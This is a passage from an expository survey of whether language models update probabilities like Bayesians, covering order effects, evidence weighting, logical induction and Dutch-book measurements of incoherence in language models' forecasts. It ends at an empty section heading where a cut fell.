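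Suppose the right forecast is 0.765, and a model gives 0.70 when the tail comes first and 0.83 when it comes last. Its forecast swings by 13 points on identical evidence. Yet its extra log loss, averaged over the two orders, is only 0.018 bits, and the average of its two forecasts is almost exactly right. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss always splits this way:

average extra loss over orders = extra loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using a single order.

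The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the order makes no difference.

They measured the extra loss on Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. After 256 observations, and with 1% uniform guessing mixed in to rule out extreme forecasts, the 7B and 14B models were 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction worse than a Bayesian on coin flips, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits worse on a source with four symbols. In other tasks, the extra loss from order ranged from trivial to substantial. On 1,200 exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered the log loss by 0.002, in natural-log units. On questions answered from retrieved passages, averaging lowered the loss by 0.010 per token for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.104 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

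The order effects seem to come from positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's place in the text. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with four common encodings and with none. Without an encoding, the forecast did not depend on order, because the network could not distinguish one order from another. With an encoding, order had a slight effect. After 200 flips, the averaged forecasts were about 0.002 bits per flip worse than a Bayesian's, and forecasts for the worst order sampled were between 0.005 and 0.010 worse.

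In the already trained Qwen 2.5 7B, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variation between orders of the examples by a factor of 21, but raised log loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised log loss from 0.124 to 0.660. Order usually matters in text, so a network trained on text benefits from using order, and it apparently continues to do so to some extent on data where order means nothing.

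A small extra loss does not show that a forecaster is Bayesian if a simpler rule would do as well, so Chlon and colleagues compared the models with a maximum-likelihood forecaster, which gives each outcome its raw frequency so far. After four flips, Qwen 2.5 7B's order-averaged forecasts were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian ones and 0.145 bits from the raw frequencies. By 256 flips, the two rules' forecasts are too close for the comparison to be useful. Raw frequency is also easy to beat, because it gives zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred. Against the add-one rule, which is Bayesian with a uniform prior, the differences were tiny and went in both directions. The comparison therefore shows that the models leave some probability for unseen outcomes, as a Bayesian would, but it does not establish how they do it.

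The reply supports the claim that language models can forecast simple sources nearly as well as a Bayesian, measured by average log loss, but it requires giving up the claim that a model's forecast in a particular conversation is a posterior predictive. This matters because a user has one conversation, with the evidence in one order. The reply also relies on judging a model by its next forecast, but a reasoner can get that forecast right and still be badly prepared for what comes after it.

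### Updating over many turns

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tracked the forecasts of seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, as evidence arrived over a conversation. In the simplest task, a model received the results of 100 flips of a coin, one per message, with a running count of heads and tails. The coin landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Small models' forecasts stayed too close to 50%. Larger models' forecasts differed more clearly between the three coins but often overshot, moving towards 0% or 100% when the Bayesian forecast was far from both.

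A plausible cause of the overshooting is the difference between training a model to forecast and training it to answer correctly. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a model trained on log loss does best to give heads a probability of 75%, while a model rewarded for correct answers does best to say heads every time.

The number of flips per message also affected accuracy, although it carries no information about the coin. Qwen 2.5 3B was off by an average of 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten, and 18.2 with all 100 in a single message.

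Another task separates what a model infers from how it uses the inference. Samanta and colleagues gave the model 50 film ratings by one user, with the titles replaced by labels, and descriptions of four types of user. The model then gave probabilities for the user's type and for the user's rating of another film. They scored each answer by its total variation distance from the Bayesian answer, from 0 for identical distributions to 100 for distributions with no overlap.

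| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user's type but worse at forecasting the rating. A Bayesian forecasts the rating by averaging the types' rating habits, weighted by how likely the user is to be each type. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Bayesian had the full rating distributions, while the models saw only average ratings for each type, and none for the film in question. But small and large models had the same limited information, so this does not by itself explain why the larger ones did worse.

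### The evidence behind a forecast

Two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One sees one head in two flips and the other sees 20 heads in 40, so both give the next flip a 50% chance of landing heads. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The first person should move to (1 + 10 + 1)/(2 + 10 + 2), or 86%, and the second to (20 + 10 + 1)/(40 + 10 + 2), or 60%. The second should move less because their 50% forecast rested on twenty times as much evidence.

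In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current forecast, from its weight, which is how much evidence the belief counts for. To measure weight, they gave models some evidence about a coin, added 16 new flips, and compared how strongly the final estimate depended on the proportion of heads in the old evidence and in the new flips. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior and 64 old flips, those dependences are 64/82 and 16/82. The old evidence counts four times as much as the 16 new flips, so its weight is 64 flips.

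They presented the 64 flips either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. They asked for the estimate either as the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips or as the probability of heads on the next one. A Bayesian would have 64 in every cell.

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
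| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across nine open models, the weight of a record ranged from 20 to 53 and the weight of a summary from 9 to 151. The weights were no closer to 64 in larger models. Li and colleagues tested six models starting from matched estimates. In five of them, the same 16 flips still moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far when presented in one form as in the other.

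Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of their evidence and re-estimate its weight from the text each time. Two results support this. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. With a written total, 64 flips counted as 58 to 67 in either form. The models used the written total even when they had miscounted.

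The other result comes from changing the forecast without any text, by adding a direction to the network's internal activations. In two 8B models, 16 new flips reduced that change to at most 12% and 24% of its original size, while evidence in the prompt kept 42% and 43% of its effect. A neutral passage of the same length left the change in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the change made through activations lasted about as well as evidence in the prompt, so the proposal does not fit every model equally well.

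Some of the leading commercial models come close to the Bayesian standard. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a summary and the record a weight near 64. Claude did so with a reasoning step that users cannot switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Researchers see only these models' replies, so they cannot tell whether the weight comes from the immediate answer or from computation before it.

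### When a Bayesian defence explains too much

A defender of the Bayesian account can say that the model has a different prior. Wakayama and Suzuki point out that order may legitimately matter when a source changes over time or when somebody chooses each observation based on the last. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* treats exchangeable priors as a special case of a wider class that allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. A model whose prior assumes a changing source should fail the shuffling test. But every network is Bayesian under some prior, so if the theorist may choose the prior after the test, no failure can count against the account.

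Ozelim and Zenil look for a limit on a Bayesian's loss that holds for any prior. As with Solomonoff's mixture, a Bayesian who gives the true program a weight w loses at most log₂(1/w) bits when predicting its output. They had language models predict the outputs of programs symbol by symbol, including where each output ends. In 39% of 23,998 cases, the model lost over 20 bits, which a Bayesian could do only by giving the true program a weight below one in a million. Guessing evenly among 0, 1 and "end" would have lost at most 14.3 bits. Most of the excess came from predicting where the output ends. Counting only the predictions of 0s and 1s, the loss exceeded 20 bits in 8% of cases. But no finite test can exclude every prior, since a theorist can always make w smaller.

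The other defence is that the model performs approximate inference. One common version, due to the economist David Grether, raises the prior to a power α and the likelihood to a power β before multiplying them. Cheng and colleagues use it as one of their models of human updating. In Bayes' rule, both powers equal 1. A β below 1 means that the reasoner learns too little from the evidence, and a β above 1 means that it learns too much. After three heads and a tail from the bag, β = 0.5 gives a forecast of 0.68 and β = 2 gives 0.798. Every forecast between 0.5 and 0.8 matches some value of β, so fitting β to a single forecast does not explain it.

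The same model makes some testable predictions once the prior is fixed. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the forecast after k heads in n flips is (βk + 1)/(βn + 2), which approaches the raw frequency as β grows but never passes it. Overreaction of this kind therefore cannot explain why larger models in BayesBench forecast well above 75% for a 75% coin. A prior that favours coins near 0% and 100% could explain it, but the forecast for a fair coin would then also swing from one extreme to the other whenever the majority of flips switched between heads and tails. A researcher can check for these swings.

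The weights that Li and colleagues measured are harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. If a coin's flips are independent, a record of them and its summary contain the same information about the coin. A model might distrust the summary, but distrust would lower its weight below 64, and Qwen3.8-27B gave it 151. No belief about the coin can explain why the answer depends on whether the question concerns one flip or a hundred. The remaining explanation is that the models approximate Bayesian updating, but it must specify an approximation that predicts the direction of each error. The idea that models re-estimate the weight from the text partly does this, since it implies that writing out the counts should bring the weight back to 64. It does not yet explain why Qwen3.8-27B overweights a summary that Qwen3.5-397B almost ignores.

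## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient bettor can exploit

Logical induction is a theory of logical uncertainty. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π and knows no shortcut should presumably assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7. A standard Bayesian cannot do this, because the probability must be 0 if the digit is not a 7. If it is a 7, the Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out.

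The usual betting argument for the laws of probability is just as demanding. A Dutch book is a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that makes them lose whatever happens. To be safe from every Dutch book, a person's probabilities must be coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution agrees with all of them. Suppose a person gives a 10% probability to the digit being a 7, when it is actually a 4. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can charge them 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 on a 7, and they are certain to lose, so only someone who knew every digit would be safe. Logical induction keeps the betting test but considers only computationally efficient bettors. A bettor counts as successful only if it can win without limit while risking a limited amount.

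### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed an earlier, simpler test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. It uses the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, where each added arrow repeats the previous operation. The first is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and a fraction log₁₀ 2 of the powers of 3, about 30.1%, begin with a 1. A program passes if its probability for "the first digit is a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as the number of arrows grows.

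A programmer could write 0.30103 into the program, so the researchers built one that finds such figures itself. It uses short programs to pick out groups of similar sentences, then looks for a probability close to the fraction of true sentences among those it has had time to check. They proved that this works for any simple sequence of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. The arrow numbers are only conjectured to form such a sequence.

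The program gives each sentence one probability and never revises it. The researchers left open whether a program could pass the test and also settle on coherent probabilities for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Logical induction lets the reasoner revise its probabilities every day, so it can learn frequencies and still have its probabilities become coherent in the limit.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

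The theory starts with a deductive process that produces growing sets of proved sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

On day n, the reasoner states a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%. The reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at the stated price.

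A trader is a program that produces a betting strategy for each day. The strategy turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders to buy or sell. The trader is efficient if it writes down its strategy for day n in a number of steps at most polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. Orders must also vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

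Many shares remain undecided for a long time, so the theory values them in every way that the proofs still allow. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it does not conflict, by elementary logic, with anything in Dₙ. Let Tᵢ stand for the trades of day i, including the cash paid or received, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the total value of the trader's position in world W. The trader exploits the prices if the set of values

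{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader risks at most $49.50 before then and gains 50 cents every day afterwards. A trader can also exploit prices without knowing which sentences are true. If the process proves "φ or ψ", then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever decided. A trader who can repeat this purchase indefinitely exploits the market.

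A process satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Such traders may still make money from a logical inductor, but those with bounded risk can make only bounded gains.

### A trader that buys sevens

Even a far digit of π can be predictable by these standards. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so some efficient trader could work out each digit on the day it came up, and the prices would have to approach 0 or 1. For the digits to stay uncertain, they must be further out. Garrabrant and colleagues use position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by n = 4 the position itself has too many digits to write down.

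One possible trader checks the price of "digit Ack(n, n) of π is a 7" each day. It buys a whole share at 8 cents or less, a fraction of a share between 8 and 9 cents, and nothing above 9 cents. Buying fractions keeps its orders continuous in the price. It never holds more than one undecided share in total, so after buying one it waits for the deductive process to settle that digit.

Now suppose the price is 7 cents on infinitely many days. The trader buys a share, waits for the answer (perhaps for an immense number of days) and buys again the next time the price is low. After 1,000 settled shares it has paid $70 and, if a tenth of the digits were sevens, has received about $100. The gains grow without limit. The losses are limited, because an early run of bad luck costs a finite amount and the one undecided share can cost only a few cents more. In general, if the trader buys a full share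 at prices up to 0.1 − ε, then from some day on, in every plausible world,

net worth ≥ −1 + (ε/4) × (number of shares bought).

So the trader exploits the market, and no logical inductor can keep returning to such a price. The argument works for any ε above 0, however small. A similar trader that sells when the price is above 0.1 + ε rules out prices that stay too high. The only remaining possibility is

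Pₙ("digit Ack(n, n) of π is a 7") → 0.1.

The limit of one undecided share is essential. A trader that bought every day would hold more and more undecided shares, and in some plausible world all of them would be worthless. Its possible losses would be unbounded, so it would not count as exploiting the market even if it did well in the end.

The argument also assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that if an efficient rule selects infinitely many of them, a tenth of those will be sevens, even if the rule uses the market's prices. The assumption has to cover such rules because the trader buys only when the price is low. Nobody has proved it for these digits of π. Each price stays near 0.1 only until the reasoner learns more, and it ends at 0 or 1.

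### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by constructing one.

The algorithm starts by listing the efficient traders. No general method can tell whether a program is efficient, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial, and runs the program in each pair only for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list.

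Next, the algorithm caps traders' losses. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses past its budget in some plausible world. If a trader exploits the market, its losses are bounded, so at least one copy has a budget large enough that the algorithm never shrinks its orders.

The algorithm then combines all the copies into one trader, weighting the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader can never lose more than that. If any single trader could gain without limit, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would gain without limit too. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the combined trader from exploiting it.

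Finally, it sets prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Imagine starting from some prices, seeing what the trader would order, and adjusting each price by the rule

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

Purchases push a price up and sales push it down. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices the trader orders nothing, except perhaps shares it buys for $1 or sells for $0, neither of which can make a profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough that the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Its total gains therefore never exceed ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. Since the combined trader cannot exploit these prices, no efficient trader can.

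Traders' orders have to vary continuously with the price because some sentences refer to their own price. Let χ be "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If a trader bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above, no price would be stable. If its orders are continuous, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between, so that price is stable.

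### What the criterion guarantees

The price of each sentence φ, Pₙ(φ), approaches a limit, P∞(φ). If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at the bottom of each swing and sell it at the top, gaining 20 cents each time. Logical inductors therefore avoid the endless swings that Demski and Garrabrant described in reasoners that simply update on each new proof. But the theorem doesn't give a date by which a price settles or constrain the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days, so it could give every sentence a probability of 0 on day 23.

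The limiting prices are coherent. Theorems have a limit of 1, disprovable sentences have a limit of 0, and if the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true, then

P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

Before the limit, the prices can be incoherent. On day 17, "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents while ψ alone costs 1 cent. For a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. If its price approached 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5 and so on, and own an unlimited number of shares for at most $1 in total. A logical inductor can therefore see every instance of a general claim confirmed and still never become certain of the claim, if the axioms do not prove it. No computable reasoner with coherent limits can always become certain in such cases.

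The limiting beliefs, P∞, also apply to ordinary observations. If some sentences stand for the bits of an unknown sequence, P∞ gives every possible opening of that sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. Like Solomonoff's mixture, P∞ is not computable, so this result does not make Solomonoff induction practical.

The most distinctive result is that a logical inductor learns provable patterns before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

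Pₙ(φₙ) → 1,

however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The inductor eventually becomes nearly certain, by day n, that the output for input n is one of the three, although running the program might take until long after day n. Its prices for the three outputs also add up to nearly 1, even when it cannot tell which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The result covers patterns across infinitely many sentences, so it does not establish that the price of any one conjecture is sensible today.

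Calibration is more delicate. Take all the days on which the price of that day's sentence is close to 80%. If the frequency of truth on those days converges, it converges to about 80%. More generally, let an efficient rule, which may use the prices, give each day i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. Let tᵢ be 1 if that day's sentence is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. The average error,

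Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0.

The average error may not converge to 0, even if every price is reasonable. Imagine sentences grouped into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block depends on a different distant digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at 50%. But if the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. The average error is guaranteed to converge to 0 only when the selected sentences are spaced widely enough for an efficient program to work out each answer before the next forecast is due.

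A logical inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own prices. For margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that

if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ.

If the price lies outside the range by more than the margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it lies outside. The guarantee does not cover the very edge of the range, where the prices of paradoxical sentences end up. If χₙ is "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80%", its price approaches 80% so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on.

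The inductor also has beliefs about its later prices. As n grows, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches the inductor's estimate of its own price for φₙ on a chosen later day. This is the martingale property again, but here the belief can change because the reasoner has thought for longer, without any new observation. As with the other theorems, the property can fail by any amount on any finite number of days.

### Three objections

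*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign a probability to an unproved statement. Most objections concern how far it is from anything a real reasoner could use.

The guarantees are asymptotic, and no logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic can have a computable rate of convergence. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any level below 1, a deadline after which the price must stay above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price at or below some level after that level's deadline. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem has a limit below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems, so no program can compute the deadlines.

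One reply is that asymptotic results are normal in theoretical computer science, and this one is valuable as an existence proof. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has twelve of them. Two of these are that it is computable and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten follow from those two. This strongly supports the criterion as an ideal.

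The construction also limits how much a trader can gain in total. The combined trader gains less than $1 and can lose at most $2 on its other parts, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 20th trader with a $1 budget, that is about $6.3 million. A trader making 2 cents per share on mispriced digits could buy more than 300 million shares before reaching this limit. The limit would be far higher for a program 100 bits long, which might come around 2¹⁰⁰th in a list ordered by length. The bound is therefore far too loose to predict what a system will believe after a known amount of computation.

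The algorithm is also far too slow to run. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" but give no figure, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The search for prices alone is infeasible at any useful scale, since checking a single list of prices for 100 sentences by brute force requires going through 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) combinations of true and false. The algorithm must also simulate the traders on its list, so in the long run it uses more computing time than any one trader it protects against. This construction doesn't protect a reasoner from bettors with as much computing power as its own.

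*Logical Induction* defends its algorithm by comparing it with Solomonoff induction. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but weighted mixtures of predictors, the idea behind it, are common in practical machine learning. The paper suggests, but does not test, a version that covers a narrow domain, admits only very fast traders, and finds approximately stable prices by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Restricting the traders reduces the computation needed but weakens the guarantees, since prices need only reflect patterns that the remaining traders can find.

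Finally, a logical inductor has beliefs but makes no choices, including choices about its own thinking. Its algorithm cannot direct effort to one sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Horvitz's hypothetical intensive-care program had to decide when a better estimate was no longer worth the delay. A logical inductor cannot make that decision, so it would keep revising its estimate, along with its prices for many irrelevant sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate decision-making program could consult an inductor about which mathematical facts are related, but they describe this as speculation. Choosing between actions raises a further problem, because an agent may have to consider what would follow from an action it can prove it will not take.

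### Where a neural network could fit

We can show without an experiment that a trained network is not a logical inductor, because it gives the same sentence the same probability every day. If it gives a truth of arithmetic a probability of 90%, a trader can pay 90 cents each day for a share that pays $1 once the sentence is proved, and so gain 10 cents a day forever after the proof appears. Fixed probabilities could be safe from all such traders only if they were already coherent with all the consequences of the axioms, which no computable assignment can be. Every trained network therefore fails the criterion, so we can't use this failure to judge the quality of a network's probabilities.

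In language models, the training run and the reasoning trace (the model's written working) both involve revision, but they correspond only loosely to logical induction.

| Part of the theory | Training run | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Day | A training step | A stretch of written working |
| Price | The network's probability at that step | The probability the model would give if it stopped there |
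| Deductive process | Training text or automatic checks that reveal answers | Results worked out so far |
| Trader's opportunity | A regular error that further training could correct | A predictable change between early and late beliefs |
| Main mismatch | Nothing directly forces answers to different questions to agree | The weights are fixed, so the model does not learn from one trace to the next |

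The comparison with training works best for patterns within one kind of question. If a network regularly assigns a probability of 7% to claims that are true 10% of the time, a trader could profit from the error, and training pushes the network to correct it because doing so lowers the log loss. But the log-loss argument for Bayesian forecasting already predicts this, so finding that a network had learned such frequencies would not favour logical induction over computational Bayesianism.

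The theories differ more clearly in how they treat relations between questions. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 70% to a claim and 40% to its negation. If these are prices, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, whichever is true. In a logical inductor, such a trader pushes the sum of the two prices towards $1, even before anyone knows the answer. Log loss penalises each forecast separately, so it corrects the mismatch only to the extent that the training data contain questions like both of these. Treating the training run as a logical inductor therefore predicts more consistency between answers than training gives reason to expect.

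A reasoning trace is closer to the original idea of changing one's mind by thinking. The martingale property is the natural test for it. Suppose a model answers questions of some recognisable type, and its average probability for the first option is 60% before it starts writing and 75% when it finishes. A trader who bought shares in that option at the start and sold them at the end would make 15 cents per share on average. A logical inductor facing an endless supply of such questions would learn to start higher. A model with fixed weights will start the next conversation at 60% again, unless its developers train it on the results or it can consult notes from earlier sessions. An agent that keeps such notes is closer to the reasoner Garrabrant and colleagues ask readers to imagine, who fills in one column of a large spreadsheet each day and builds on the earlier columns.

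Even for these processes, no finite record can show whether the criterion holds, because changing any finite number of days doesn't affect the result. The theory also gives little detail about individual revisions, and does not predict how far one line of working should move one probability. In a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

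To get a measurable prediction, researchers have to replace the infinite game with a finite one, fixing the statements, stakes and bettors in advance. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) does this for language models. It defines the largest guaranteed profit that limited classes of bettors can make from a model's probabilities when they trade at most one share in total.

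## Can language models' probabilities be exploited?

A guaranteed profit of this kind exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. De Finetti proved this in 1937 for any finite set of events with known logical relations.

If a single probability distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities, then every combination of bets at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so none can make money in every outcome. Conversely, if no distribution agrees with them, some combination of bets makes money in every outcome. To find it, treat the stated probabilities of n events as a point in n-dimensional space. The coherent points form a solid shape whose corners are possible outcomes, with a coordinate of 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that doesn't. The stated point lies outside this shape, so a flat surface can separate the two. The direction at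 right angles to that surface gives the number of shares of each event to buy or sell.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measurement. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A bettor chooses how many shares bᵢ of each event to buy, with negative numbers for sales, and trades at most one share in total. The largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

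max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Its optimal value also equals the smallest ε for which changing each probability by at most ε can make the whole set coherent.

In their worked example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return landing between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to its landing between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to its landing between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two narrow ranges add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a share in each narrow range, for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a share in the wide range for 27.22 cents. If the return lands in the wide range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one of the narrow ranges and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it lands elsewhere, nobody pays anything.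 The bettor keeps 1.11 cents either way, a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the returns by their standard deviation and split the results into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. They asked about 14 events: each single range, each pair and each set of three. They asked each question in a separate session with no access to the others. The sample covered 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) from late 2025. Including all the variations, 15 models gave 365,100 answers.

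The average guaranteed profit per unit staked was lowest against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 0.0021, and highest against Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199. It would be 0.25 against a forecaster that answered 50% to all 14 questions. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005, so it does not explain even GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The guaranteed profit against that model was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

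The models hardly differed in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a forecast and the result (1 or 0), ran from 0.197 to 0.216. The scores were close mainly because one day's stock return is hard to predict. A forecaster that gave each range of returns a 25% chance would score 0.214 on these 14 events whatever happened, and nobody can do much better. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could affect their accuracy but would not justify incoherent forecasts.

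Random variation explains little of the result. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five passes, and averaging the passes reduced the profit only modestly.

The bettor could guarantee more profit when the questions were logically linked. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding 16 joint events (such as one stock falling sharply while the other rises a little) increased the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average. Part of that increase is automatic, since extra events can't reduce the profit of a bettor who is free to ignore them, so they also compared sets of equal size. In the "linked" sets, four joint events split up a single range of the first stock, so their probabilities have to add up to that range's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint events belonged to different ranges. The linked sets yielded 0.0010 more profit for two stocks and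 0.0021 more for two days. They yielded more because a bettor can exploit errors that violate an exact sum but would be consistent with a looser constraint. The difference doesn't show that links confuse the model, which saw one question at a time in both cases.

Context did affect the answers themselves. Showing the model two stocks made its forecasts for each one less coherent. So did adding a news headline, or instructions to count past returns in each range and then apply judgment. Irrelevant remarks also made the forecasts less coherent, in the worst cases increasing the profit about tenfold. One of the two most harmful was a note from the user that their gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. The effect of this note is partly defensible. It accompanied every question, so the user was giving 70% to both an event and its opposite, and any forecaster that gives the user's opinion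 some weight will inherit that incoherence. But GPT-OSS-120B also became less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, which expresses no opinion about the event.

### Does coherence make forecasts better?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already linked coherence to accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used ten separate rules instead of one complete test. One rule requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 100%. Another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. They counted a check as failed if the mismatch was at least as bad as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed between 18% and 66% of the checks, depending on the rule and the source of the questions.

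Across the forecasters tested, overall inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. The correlation was highest for the conditional rule, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. The error rate on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may exist because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

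Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them coherent. Their program took a question, generated related ones, adjusted the forecasts to be consistent with each other, and returned the adjusted forecast for the original question. This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

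*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* explains that moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to lower the total squared error, whatever the outcome. But the guarantee covers the whole set of questions, so the forecast for the original question can still get worse. The guaranteed gain can also be very small, since it equals the squared distance between the two sets. For Mistral Small 3.2, the repair would lower the average Brier score by at least 0.003 on the stock questions. In the worked example with a profit of 0.011, the guaranteed gain is about 0.00003.

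### An efficient bettor against a fixed forecaster

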